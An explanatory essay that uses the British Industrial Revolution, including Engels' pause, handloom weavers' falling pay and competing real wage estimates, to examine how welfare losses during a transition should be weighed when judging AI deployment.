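# How to weigh welfare losses during a transition when assessing whether AI deployment goes well

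## The problem and the British precedent in brief

Between about 1760 and 1870, the Industrial Revolution turned Britain from an economy of hand production into one of machines, factories and large towns. It is the best-known case of a technological change that made later generations far richer while many people who lived through its first decades may have gained little or lost. Economists, officials and religious leaders now cite it in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about the facts. They also disagree, usually without saying so, about whether a change has gone well if it leaves a country rich after a century but makes some of its people worse off for decades on the way.

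Nobody seriously disputes that industrialisation eventually made British workers richer. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009), an economic historian, found that British real wages (money wages divided by the cost of living) rose by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900. In the sixty years before 1840, they had risen by only 12 per cent while output per worker rose by 46 per cent. Allen named this earlier period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of the English working class in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

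How good or bad this looks depends a lot on which years one compares. The economist Clark Nardinelli calculates the change over two periods in Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, an encyclopedia entry that predates Allen's work. From 1760 to 1860, real income per person roughly doubled. The poorer 65 per cent of the population would have been worse off only if their share of all income had fallen by more than about half. It fell from about 29 per cent to about 25 per cent, so their average income rose by more than 70 per cent. Nardinelli concludes that the optimists have won on the big issue.

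The margin was much smaller from 1790 to 1840. Income per person grew by about 0.3 per cent a year, or some 16 per cent over the half-century. The poorer group would have gained nothing if its share of income had fallen to 86 per cent of its 1790 level, even before any allowance for crowding, pollution or child labour. Most economic historians think inequality grew in those years, but they disagree about how much. Very few of the people working in 1790 were still alive to benefit from the better result by 1860.

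### Terms

A *transition* is the period between a technology's first wide use and the point where its effects on work and incomes have settled. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) notes that the term "Industrial Revolution" often covers only the 1760s to the 1830s, but Britain's transition lasted longer. An account that stops in the 1830s leaves out most of the growth in wages. Extending it to about 1870 adds three decades of rising pay and the start of the long fall in death rates.

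A *cohort* is a group of people who were born or started work in the same span of years. Cohorts matter because a transition can last longer than a working life. A Lancashire child who started work at ten in 1795 was fifty-five in 1840, when, according to Allen's figures, wages were only beginning to keep pace with output.

Within a cohort, the *exposed group* is the people whose work or living conditions the technology changes most. The standard British example is handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home or in small workshops. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative tells their story in its May 2026 brief, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*. Spinning machines helped them at first, because cheap yarn raised demand for weavers. Then the power loom mechanized weaving. In 1806 handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers;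 by 1820 they earned 25 per cent less. The brief draws on *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), which recounts that the economist David Ricardo, a contemporary of the weavers, first believed machinery would help workers and later changed his mind.

*Welfare* means how well a person's life goes, and income is only one part of it. For example, there is evidence that some of the weavers turned down better-paid factory jobs because conditions there were so bad and because they would have lost control over their working day. Wage data show the income they gave up, but not the working conditions and control they kept.

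The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people without the technology, or with a slower rollout. It is easy to confuse with conditions before the technology arrived. Crafts estimates that real earnings grew by only 11.6 per cent between 1770 and 1820. But Britain's population was growing at more than twice the rate that the older economy could have supported without falling wages. Crafts estimates from the earlier relation between population and pay that the extra people would once have cut real wages by about a quarter, and so calls the rise "really quite a good outcome". That judgement assumes the population would have grown just as fast without the new industries, which is open to doubt.

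A slower rollout raises a different difficulty, because on Allen's account the high profits of the early decades paid for the investment that later raised wages. If he is right, sharing the gains sooner might have left Britain with less to share in 1870, unless the money for investment had come from elsewhere.

The *discount rate* is the percentage by which an assessor reduces the weight of welfare for each year it lies in the future. At 1 per cent a year, a gain sixty years away counts for about 55 per cent of the same gain today, and at 3 per cent it counts for about 17 per cent. Engels' pause lasted roughly sixty years, so a small change in the rate can determine whether the good wages of the 1850s make up for the bad ones of the 1790s.

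### A short timeline

- 1760s: machinery begins to spread through the textile trades. Richard Arkwright patents the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine, in 1769, the year before Crafts starts his comparison of wages and output.
- 1800 to 1820: the power loom spreads, on the dating of the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, although handloom weavers go on outnumbering cotton factory workers until 1833.
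- 1837: civil registration of births, marriages and deaths begins in England and Wales. The General Register Office's *Discover your family history* gives the day as 1 July.
- About 1850: real wages settle into growth in line with productivity, according to Allen.
- 1870s: national mortality begins its lasting fall. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, places this after half a century in which life expectancy had apparently stood still.

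Historians disagree about when wages began to rise. According to Nardinelli, nearly everyone agrees that growth was slow at best before 1820 and rapid after 1840, so optimists and pessimists now disagree only about the twenty years in between. Those years were most of the remaining working life of a person in mid-career in 1820.

The registration date matters because it limits what historians can know. For the years before 1837, they have to estimate death rates from parish registers, and Davenport points out that the parish studies behind the national figures left out the large towns. Scotland's registration started later, in 1855 (The National Archives, *Where to go for birth, marriage and death certificates*). The evidence is therefore thinnest for some of the places and years where conditions may have been worst.

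### Three ways to score a transition

There are three main candidates for a rule that would turn facts like these into a verdict.

End-state scoring rates a transition by conditions after it ends. Path scoring adds up everyone's welfare in every period, using stated weights. Worst-off scoring rates the transition by the cohort or group that fares worst, or loses most.

The rules require different evidence. A historian who scores Britain by its end state needs sound figures for about 1870 and a view of what 1870 would have looked like without the machines. Scoring the path requires decade-by-decade estimates for the whole population and a discount rate. Finding the worst-off group requires breaking averages down by group, since a national wage index can hold steady while handloom weavers lose most of their income.

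### The precedent in the argument about AI

Crafts observed with unease in 2020 that worries about AI and robots had revived economists' interest in the British case. He argued that anyone using the period as a template for AI should start from the best available estimates, which he read as showing that labour's share of national income hardly changed. He saw the period mainly as one of slow productivity growth, which makes it a weak guide to a technology that people fear will raise productivity fast at workers' expense.

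The comparison has since spread well beyond economic history. The business magazine Fortune (2026) explained Engels' pause to readers wondering why their bosses like AI more than they do, and described workers' pay as stagnant for more than fifty years. On 1 December 2026 a Chinese news portal published a commentary by 蒋 (2026), *人工智能浪潮下，如何避免“恩格斯停顿”？* ("How can we avoid an 'Engels' pause' in the wave of AI?").

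Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, recalled the uprooted families and new kinds of poverty that his predecessor Leo XIII had seen in 1891, and called AI "a transformation of similar magnitude". By 1891 average real wages in Britain had been rising for about half a century, yet Leo XIII, looking at industrial society as a whole, still found a great deal of misery.

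The MIT brief, the most careful version of the pessimistic case, argues that AI may raise average productivity but that there is "no guarantee" workers will share in the gains. For that to happen, the technology or the industries that grow up around it must create new work, and workers must have enough bargaining power and political voice to claim part of the proceeds. The weavers had neither for at least the first two decades of the nineteenth century. Cotton factories were growing too slowly to employ many of them, no other trade nearby was booming, and they had no legal right to bargain together. The weavers were an exposed group, so their case shows that a technology can ruin the people it displaces while output rises sharply, but it leaves open how large such a group would be under AI.

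*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, makes the optimistic case that past disruptive technologies, including steam, "ultimately lead to greater employment and earnings". The council allows that AI could be an exception if it comes to work as independently as people do, or if it raises productivity sharply without creating new demand for labour. It says it focuses on long-run trends because the short run is always volatile. This is end-state scoring, though the council does not call it that, because a claim about what ultimately happens can hold even if a weaver had lost most of his income by 1820.

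Other optimists dispute the history itself. In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. The paper argues that activists who want to slow AI rely on a story that is "at best contested". It notes that many historians find that the average worker did not wait fifty years for higher pay. War debts and bad harvests also held incomes down, and labour productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830, which left little new output for owners or workers to take.

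The productivity figure matches Crafts's, and the timing of wage growth is indeed disputed. The piece is weaker on motives. It treats "Engels's pause" as suspect because it takes the phrase to be Engels's own, but Allen coined it in 2009. It also never mentions the handloom weavers. The average worker's pay could have started rising in the 1820s, as the think tank believes, and the weavers' trade could still have collapsed as the MIT brief describes.

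A third use of the precedent is to ask what Britain might have done differently. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) accepts that wages caught up with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. But Kishtainy argues that governments today, if they have the will, can steer a technology in ways that governments early in that century could not. Kishtainy also expects AI, if computing is any guide, to affect productivity sooner than steam did, whose gains came only after 1830. An AI transition might therefore be much shorter than Britain's, which would spare later cohorts but give people already in work fewer years to retrain or move.

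As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them. More than a billion people use AI. Historians can assess Britain's transition knowing how it turned out. But companies deciding how fast to release these systems, and governments deciding what to do for people whose work the systems take over, have to act before anyone knows the outcome. The rule they use to assess the transition affects which losses they need to start measuring now.

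## Choosing the comparison and the people who count

An assessor can measure a loss against the past, against the same years without the technology, or against the same years with a slower or better governed rollout. People usually judge their own losses against the past, because they remember it. Only the comparison with a world without the technology isolates the technology's effect. But hardly anyone gets to choose that world, so a government weighing a policy mostly needs the comparison with a different rollout.

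Suppose the weavers of a small town earn 100 pence a week before machines arrive and 95 pence twenty years later, adjusted for prices. The town's population has grown, and without machines the extra workers would have pushed pay down to 80 pence. If the machines had arrived over forty years instead of twenty, pay would now be 102 pence.

| Comparison | Pay in the comparison | Result for the weavers |
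|---|---|---|
| The past | 100 | Loss of 5 |
| No machines | 80 | Gain of 15 |
| Slower rollout | 102 | Loss of 7 |

The weavers take home 95 pence in every row. Historians can look up the 100-pence figure, at least in principle, but they have to estimate the 80 and the 102, and such estimates differ widely in the British case.

### What else was happening in Britain

Economists have modelled population growth more fully than any other confounder (a separate cause whose effects an assessor could mistake for those of machines). *The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) estimates how English wages, births and deaths affected one another from 1570 to 1850. In their model, wage growth equals *c*, a steady rate that stands for technological progress, minus β times population growth, where β measures how much extra workers depress pay. Wages therefore hold steady when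 population grows at *c* divided by β. That rate was 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 (1.28 divided by 3.18) and 1.5 per cent afterwards, which is about the peak rate of actual population growth, reached around 1815. The journal version, *Considering the Counterfactual* (Crafts and Mills, 2022), gives the same two figures.

Real earnings in 1840 were 111.5, taking 1780 as 100. The model estimates that they would have been 12 if the population had boomed without the industrial economy's greater capacity to absorb people, and about 215 if the economy had gained that capacity without the boom.

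The 12 can't be taken literally, because, as Crafts and Mills say, a collapse in pay would have set off drastic changes in births and deaths long before then. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. In their simulation, earnings are 78 per cent below the 1780 level by 1820, about three times the loss Crafts had estimated using an older and much lower value of β. The estimates imply that population growth without industry would have made workers poorer, but they differ too much for anyone to subtract one from a wage series and treat the remainder as the effect of machines.

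Counties can be compared without a simulation. Between 1770 and 1840, the population of Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, rose by about 370 per cent, and farm labourers' real wages there rose by 23 per cent. In agricultural Dorset, population rose by only 80 per cent and real wages fell by 25 per cent. Crafts and Mills call these figures rough because they had to use one national price index for both counties. Dorset also doesn't show what would have happened without machines, because northern mills took spinning work from cottages in the south. Still, the difference in wage growth is large and favours the industrial county.

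All this assumes, as Crafts did, that the population would have boomed even without industry. If factory jobs encouraged people to marry younger and so have more children, industry was responsible for some of the low wages that followed. In the model, 1840 earnings would have been 61 per cent higher without the rise in births, but only 21 per cent higher without the fall in deaths. Smallpox vaccination and quarantine during epidemics explain much of the fall in deaths. Historians have attributed the extra births to jobs, to child allowances paid under the Poor Law and to changing customs. Crafts and Mills think industry was probably not the main cause but leave the question open. They concede that if industry had caused the whole boom, early nineteenth-century wages would have been much the same with or without industry.

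Britain was also at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and it borrowed heavily to pay for the wars. Williamson (1984), in *Why Was British Growth So Slow During the Industrial Revolution?*, blamed the debt for slow growth. Savers who bought government bonds had less money left for machines and houses, an effect economists call crowding out. Williamson assumed that every pound the government borrowed reduced private investment by a pound. According to Temin and Voth's (2005) summary in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution*, this assumption implies that real wages could have grown 1.3 percentage points a year faster without the wars. The wars would then be largely responsible for the slow growth of wages.

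Critics of this assumption argued that Williamson overstated the debt by using its face value, that foreigners held much of it, and that savers who expected higher taxes later would have put more money aside. Clark reviews these objections in *Debt, Deficits, and Crowding Out* and adds a test based on returns to land and houses, which should have been unusually high if the debt had left the economy short of capital. Charity records from 1725 to 1839 show no such rise, although by the 1820s the debt was worth twice the national income.

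Temin and Voth replied that returns are a poor guide, because the law capped interest on private loans at 5 per cent, so banks short of money turned borrowers away. They studied the balance sheets of Hoare's Bank in London from 1702 to 1862. When government debt rose 1 per cent above its trend, the bank's lending fell by between 0.2 and 0.34 per cent, and the effect grew over the following years. This is good evidence that crowding out happened, though it comes from a single bank with wealthy clients. It doesn't fully answer Clark's point, since the cap never applied to the returns from owning land and houses. War borrowing probably did slow investment, but much less than Williamson calculated.

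Ventura and Voth argue in *Debt into Growth* that landowners moved money out of farm improvements and into government bonds. On their theory, farms then needed fewer workers, wages fell across the economy, and factory owners put their higher profits into more factories. War debt would then have held wages down while speeding up industrialisation. A Britain at peace might have had better-paid workers and fewer mills, so an assessor could not remove the war from the comparison and leave the rest of the transition as it was.

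Bad harvests are easier to handle. Real earnings in 1800 were 18 per cent below their 1780 level, and Crafts and Mills point to a spike in grain prices. The Corn Laws kept bread expensive by restricting grain imports. From 1815 Parliament shut out foreign wheat until the domestic price reached 80 shillings a quarter, and it kept some restrictions until it repealed the laws in 1846. Looms did not cause the Corn Laws, so a comparison with a world without machines should include them, though a comparison with a better governed transition can leave them out. Death rates have other confounders, such as scarlet fever.

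### Machines or the rules around them

Acemoglu and Johnson trace the stagnation of wages to both causes in the MIT brief, weak demand for labour and workers' lack of power. Demand for labour can weaken even as productivity grows, because a machine can raise workers' average output while reducing what one additional worker contributes. Workers lacked power partly because fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832. Mill owners also informally agreed not to hire workers who had quit a nearby mill, and no one enforced the laws against combinations when employers broke them.

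Others attribute slow wage growth almost entirely to one cause. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer blame deliberate policy for the slow wage growth of recent decades and say technology had little to do with it. Crafts and Mills blame population growth, rather than labour-saving machines or exploitation, for slow wage growth in industrial Britain.

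The cotton industry allows a partial test, because workers had little political or bargaining power both when spinning was mechanised and when weaving was. Many of the spinners who lost work to machines became handloom weavers, but the weavers had no comparable work to move to when machines replaced them. The difference in outcomes must therefore lie mainly in the demand for labour.

The power loom alone does not explain what happened to the weavers, however. In Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, weavers' weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Yet in 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers, about 56,000 more than in 1806. The trade was easy to enter, and weavers could neither limit their numbers nor defend their rates. Those weaknesses probably caused much of the harm before power looms caused the rest.

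If weak bargaining power caused most of the loss, the bad score applies to the power loom as deployed in a country that kept workers from organising, and the same loom might have scored well elsewhere. A company that releases an AI system has to take existing laws as given, so it cannot excuse the harm by pointing to protections that no legislature has passed. A legislature can change the laws, so it should compare the outcome with the best rollout it could have brought about. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the design of the technology is also a choice, since employers can use AI to give workers better information or to watch them more closely.

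### Whose losses count

Most debates about British living standards consider only wage earners, often men. Home spinning had brought in money for many families, and factories later replaced skilled men with women and children, who were paid less and were easier to control. A series of men's wages includes a father's loss but not his daughter's new wage. Household income includes both, but doesn't show that a nine-year-old earned part of it. People who worked at home or for themselves often go uncounted. Econlib reports that tea and sugar consumption per person failed to rise along with wages, which led the historian Joel Mokyr to suggest that losses among these people may have cancelled out the wage earners' gains.

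Irish migration could lower the average wage in Manchester even if nobody's pay fell. A labourer who left Mayo for Manchester might earn more than he had at home but less than his new neighbours. Ireland has also been used as a comparison for England. Crafts and Mills quote the historian Thomas Ashton, who thought an England without industry could have shared the fate of Ireland, which lost about a fifth of its people to emigration, starvation and disease in the 1840s. But Ireland had been part of the same state since 1801, and its cottage spinners competed with British mills. An assessor who counts Irish people among those affected by the transition cannot also use Ireland as the example of a country without that transition.

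Outside the British Isles, the largest omission is the enslaved people who grew the cotton. The American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821 and became Lancashire's main supply. Acemoglu and Johnson note that some economic historians describe this growth without mentioning slavery or the forced migration of enslaved people across the Deep South.

*Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children* (1985) uses the heights of young enslaved children to estimate that their birth weight averaged about 5.1 pounds. That is comparable with the poorest populations of developing countries in the mid-twentieth century, and it implies that earlier estimates of infant deaths were too low. The economist Richard Steckel, using measurements from 28,000 slave manifests, found that owners altered enslaved people's net nutrition (roughly, food minus what work and illness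 use up) in response to lasting changes in prices, so the market affected how children grew.

None of this measures how much Lancashire's demand for cotton worsened the lives of enslaved people. Slavery existed before the mills, so a proper comparison would require an estimate of how much smaller it would have been, or how much sooner it would have ended, without them. But the United States held almost four million people in slavery in 1860, many of them on cotton plantations, while Britain had 240,000 handloom weavers at the peak. Even if the mills caused only a modest part of what enslaved people suffered, that part could outweigh everything in the dispute over British wages. Counting them also means the weavers are no longer the group that fared worst.

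The usual evidence of Indian textile workers' losses is India's share of world industrial output, which fell from about 25 per cent in 1750 to 2 per cent in 1900, according to *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule*. The falling share exaggerates the loss because output elsewhere was growing fast. But by the middle of the nineteenth century India had also lost all of its textile export market and much of its home market, although Indian buyers gained from cheaper cloth. It is uncertain how much of the industry's decline Britain caused. In *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent*, Clingingsmith and Williamson examine how much came from causes within India, such as political fragmentation and drought. CORE Econ's economics textbook *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* shows that Indian output per head was already falling before European powers were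 heavily involved. A comparison with India's past would therefore attribute to British machines some of a decline that began without them.

An assessor who includes both groups can still conclude that British workers were better off by 1860, but would find it much harder to claim that the whole transition had gone well by then.

National statistics can leave out the people who lose most from AI. When an American bank hands its customer support to an AI system, it may lay off nobody in the United States, because the people who answered the phones worked for a contractor in Manila. Layoff figures also leave out young people whom firms never hire, because they had no job to lose. A comparison with their own past wages shows no loss. The loss appears only when actual hiring is compared with an estimate of how many people firms would otherwise have hired, such as a pre-pandemic trend, and its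 size depends on that estimate.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to start the comparison from an unusual year. By 1820 handloom weavers' real earnings had fallen by about three quarters from the trade's best years, which ended around 1800, but by a little over half from their 1806 level. Cheap machine-spun yarn had also created those best years, so they would not have happened without machines. Starting from a bad year makes the transition look better. On the series that Crafts and Mills use, real earnings in 1840 were 37 per cent above their 1800 level but only 11.5 per cent above their 1780 level. If moving the start by a few years changes the result a lot, the result mostly reflects the choice of starting year.

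Another mistake is to compare survivors with an earlier group that includes people who have since died. If three weavers earn 4, 8 and 12 shillings and the poorest dies, average pay rises from 8 to 10 shillings although nobody has had a raise. Conversely, if vaccination saves poor children who grow up to earn low wages, the average falls and the transition looks worse because fewer people died. In both cases, the warning sign is that the group's membership changed between the two dates.

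Adding up separate explanations also risks double counting. Williamson estimates that the wars reduced wage growth by 1.3 percentage points a year, and Crafts and Mills attribute a loss of about 1 point to population. Adding both to the growth that did occur implies that wages would otherwise have risen by more than 2.4 per cent a year, nearly twice the rate that Allen found for 1840 to 1900. The two estimates must include some of the same lost growth.

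Assessors often adjust for outside events that hurt workers but not for those that helped them. ITIF is right to allow for war debt and poor harvests. But peace returned in 1815 and Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, and both changes helped workers independently of machinery. Anyone who attributes less of the hardship in the bad decades to machinery on these grounds should also attribute less of the improvement in the good decades to it.

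## Measuring wages by group as well as on average

Every comparison in the British case needs a real wage series, an estimate of what workers' pay could buy in each year. Historians have produced several that differ widely. In one, real wages double in 32 years, while in another the average working-class family gains less than 15 per cent in seven decades.

### How historians build a real wage series

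Historians start with money wages from employers' account books. They then choose a basket, meaning the amounts of food, clothing, fuel and housing that a typical family bought, and work out what it cost each year. They divide each year's money wage by that year's cost to track the growth in real wages.

Suppose a labourer's weekly pay goes from 10 shillings to 14, a rise of 40 per cent. Over the same years, food goes up by 30 per cent and rent by 60 per cent, while clothing halves in price. If the family spends 70 per cent of its budget on food, 10 per cent on rent and 20 per cent on clothing, its cost of living rises by 17 per cent and the real wage by 20 per cent (1.40 divided by 1.17). If it spends 80 per cent on food, 10 per cent on rent and 10 per cent on clothing, its cost of living rises by 25 per cent and the real wage by 12 per cent.

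If unemployment has risen from 5 to 10 per cent, average real earnings, counting people without work, are up by only 6 per cent. If each earner also supports 5 per cent more people than before, real income per person is up by 1 per cent. The labourer's pay and shop prices are the same in all four calculations.

Most historical records give pay by the day, so a historian who wants yearly incomes has to guess how many days people worked. In *Unreal Wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) avoided this guess by using payments to workers on yearly contracts. They conclude that day wages lead historians to underestimate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. In the discussion-paper version, Weisdorf and Humphries specify that these workers were men and that earlier estimates assumed too short a working year, so people earned some of the extra income by giving up free time.

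The choice of house rent index barely affects real wage growth between 1770 and 1860 as a whole, but it can change which decades look bad. Gregory Clark's index uses new lettings, while Charles Feinstein's uses the assessed value of all property. Allen points out that the two rise by almost the same amount over the period, but that Clark's rises earlier.

Acemoglu and Johnson show that estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 vary widely with the choice of wage data and price index. One set of farm wages, adjusted for where people lived, gives growth of 8 per cent with Allen's price index and 13 per cent with Clark's. Feinstein's economy-wide wages give 21 per cent, and Clark's give 40 per cent.

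### The main estimates

Lindert and Williamson made the optimistic case in *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (1983). In their index, blue-collar workers' real wages grew slowly between 1781 and 1819 and then doubled by 1851.

In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) made new estimates of earnings and prices, covering male and female manual workers from 1770 to 1870. After adjusting average earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, he found that a typical working-class family was less than 15 per cent better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

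Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209–2004*, returned to a more optimistic view, using builders' wages and a new price index. He revised his figures in 2010. Allen kept Feinstein's earnings and rejected most of Clark's changes to prices.

| Estimate | Workers covered | Period | Rise in real pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindert and Williamson | Blue-collar workers | 1819–1851 | 100% |
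| Feinstein | Average working-class family, after adjustments | 1780s–1850s | Under 15% |
| Clark, 2010 revision | Workers across the economy | 1780–1840 | 46.5% |
| Allen, headline figure | Manual workers | 1780–1840 | 12% |
| Allen, using his own price index | Manual workers | 1780–1840 | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Men on yearly contracts | 1780–1840 | 35% |

The last four rows cover the same sixty years, so they can be compared directly. Crafts, who reports the 46.5, 18 and 35 per cent figures, estimates that output per worker grew by a little under 39 per cent over those years. Pay grew faster than output per worker on Clark's figures, and almost as fast for the men in Humphries and Weisdorf's data. Only Feinstein's figures show earnings growing much more slowly.

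### Allen's explanation of the pause

In Allen's main comparison, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. His figures for shorter periods show that real wages did not grow at all for about thirty years.

| Period | Growth in output per worker, % a year | Growth in real wages, % a year |
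|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen attributes the standstill to a shortage of capital. After 1800 new techniques spread widely enough to affect the whole economy, and in his model they have the same effect as a sudden increase in the workforce. The extra effective labour needed equipment, and a growing urban workforce also needed houses and streets. Employers could not easily use less capital per worker. Allen estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2, so a 10 per cent change in the cost of labour relative to capital would change the ratio of capital to labour by only 2 per cent.

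Capital was scarce and earned high returns. The gross profit rate was about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century and more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landlords about 14 per cent of their rents. As profits took a larger share of income, investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new techniques, and wages began to rise with productivity.

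Allen set the model's parameters using the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and the model then reproduced the timing of the changes in between. This is evidence for the model, but the division of income in those two years depends partly on the disputed wage series, so the test isn't fully independent.

### Objections to the pause

Crafts accepts that real wages lagged behind output but thinks Allen's figures exaggerate the gap. Crafts helped construct the output estimates Allen used, and he calculates that they imply output per worker grew by 39 per cent, not 46. He also notes that the 12 per cent figure for wage growth comes from using Feinstein's price index, while Allen's main analysis uses Allen's own index, which gives 18 per cent. With both corrections, output per worker grew about twice as fast as real wages between 1780 and 1840, rather than nearly four times as fast.

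The larger disagreement is about who received the difference. A mill owner compares a worker's wage with the price of the cloth he sells, but the worker has to buy bread, and cloth became much cheaper relative to bread. The real product wage is the money wage divided by the prices of what Britain produced. Dividing it by output per worker gives labour's share of national income. Crafts finds that the product wage rose by 65.3 per cent between 1780 and 1850 while output per worker rose by 54.3 per cent, so labour's share must have grown by about 7 per cent of its initial size (1.653 divided by 1.543).

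Crafts estimates that labour's share of national income rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell from 55.8 to 44.4 per cent. Allen tried to rule out relative prices as the cause by repeating the calculation in current prices, and labour's share still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. The disagreement therefore comes from the estimates of national income. Crafts probably has the better case, because he used newer estimates and his result for 1860 is close to a separate estimate of 57.8 per cent for 1856.

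Part of Allen's mechanism could still hold despite this. Crafts also finds that profits grew from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of land rents. Higher profits could still have paid for the investment, with landlords bearing more of the cost than Allen thought.

For assessing welfare, though, the price of bread matters more than the price of cloth. Even if Crafts is right that employers as a class did not take a growing share of what workers produced, workers could buy only about 12 per cent more in 1820 than in 1770.

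Clark goes further and argues that workers gained more than capitalists did. Allen replied that some of Clark's price data are better than Feinstein's and some are worse, and that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. He also ran his model with Clark's wages and still found a pause, though a milder one. Crafts is not a pessimist, but he also sees "no good reason" to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf. The lower estimates are therefore in the stronger position for now, though the length of the working year is still their weak point.

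Some of these objections have come up again in the debate about AI. ITIF cites an article in the Economic History Review, apparently Lindert and Williamson's, as evidence of large material gains after 1820. ITIF doesn't mention that Feinstein re-estimated both wages and prices fifteen years after that article and found much smaller gains.

In *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), The Economist used the product wage to argue that the average employer paid workers reasonably fairly. It blamed war and grain tariffs for high food prices and concluded that the villains were "politicians, not machines". It also argued that wages grew at least as fast between 1790 and 1840 as in the half-century before. That comparison averages the flat years with better ones. On Allen's figures, wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, after forty years of slow gains.

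The magazine's other evidence is that British workers moved between kinds of work no faster before the 1850s than they do today, and that unemployment was generally modest. Both could be true while a large trade was collapsing, because most handloom weavers neither changed occupation nor became unemployed.

### The handloom weavers

Mechanised spinning made weaving a good trade. Acemoglu and Johnson count 108,000 handloom weavers in cotton in 1788. By some accounts, weavers could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week in the best years, between about 1780 and 1800.

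| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Weavers' weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Factory workers' weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |
| Average weekly pay in the industry | 200 pence | 108 pence |

Over fourteen years, the weavers' money wages fell by 59 per cent while their number grew by 30 per cent. Acemoglu and Johnson write that by 1820 weavers earned over 25 per cent less than factory workers, but their own figures give a gap of 20 per cent. The 25 per cent figure, which the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative repeats, probably came from the reverse comparison, in which factory workers earned 25 per cent more than weavers.

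Average pay in the industry fell by almost half even though factory pay rose slightly. More than half of that fall had happened by 1815, when power looms were still rare. Britain had 2,400 of them in 1813 and at least 100,000 by 1833. The weavers' pay kept falling, to 75 pence in 1830. Their number did not begin to shrink until the 1830s.

A parliamentary committee measured the fall in weavers' earnings by the average weight of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat that a week's earnings would buy. That weight fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The committee was responding to petitions from weavers, who had reason to exaggerate. But Acemoglu and Johnson point out that observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline, and records of the prices paid for weaving muslin at Bolton also show a fall after 1800.

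Weekly pay probably understates how much the weavers lost. Employers paid them by the piece, so they could partly make up for lower rates by working more, and by the 1830s they were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. If the claims about the best years are right, their daily pay fell from 120 pence to about 12.

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to explain why Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. Weaving had absorbed so many displaced spinners that many economists expected every new machine to do as little harm. As late as 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". He published his retraction in 1821, after sitting on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while the weavers' pay was collapsing. Acemoglu and Johnson have no direct evidence for this explanation, but the timing makes it plausible.

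The early experience with mechanized spinning did not predict what would happen when machines reached weaving. In 1800, an assessor who judged cotton machinery by the pay of the people it affected most could reasonably have called it a success for the weavers. An assessor using the same test in 1820 would have concluded that it had harmed them.

Moving to a factory would have limited the weavers' losses but given them little of the industry's growing wealth. Cotton factory workers' real wages rose little between about 1820 and 1850.

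### Hand spinners and child workers

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule had cut this to about 2,000 hours by 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Most hand spinners were women working at home, so men's wage series leave out their losses.

The hours saved by spinning machines are a poor guide to how many people lost their work. Britain imported about 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s. Spinning all of it by hand would have taken 13 billion hours, or more than four million people each working 3,000 hours a year. But nobody would have bought that much yarn at the price of hand spinning. A historian estimating the loss needs to know how many women were spinning before the machines came, how much they earned, and what they did afterwards.

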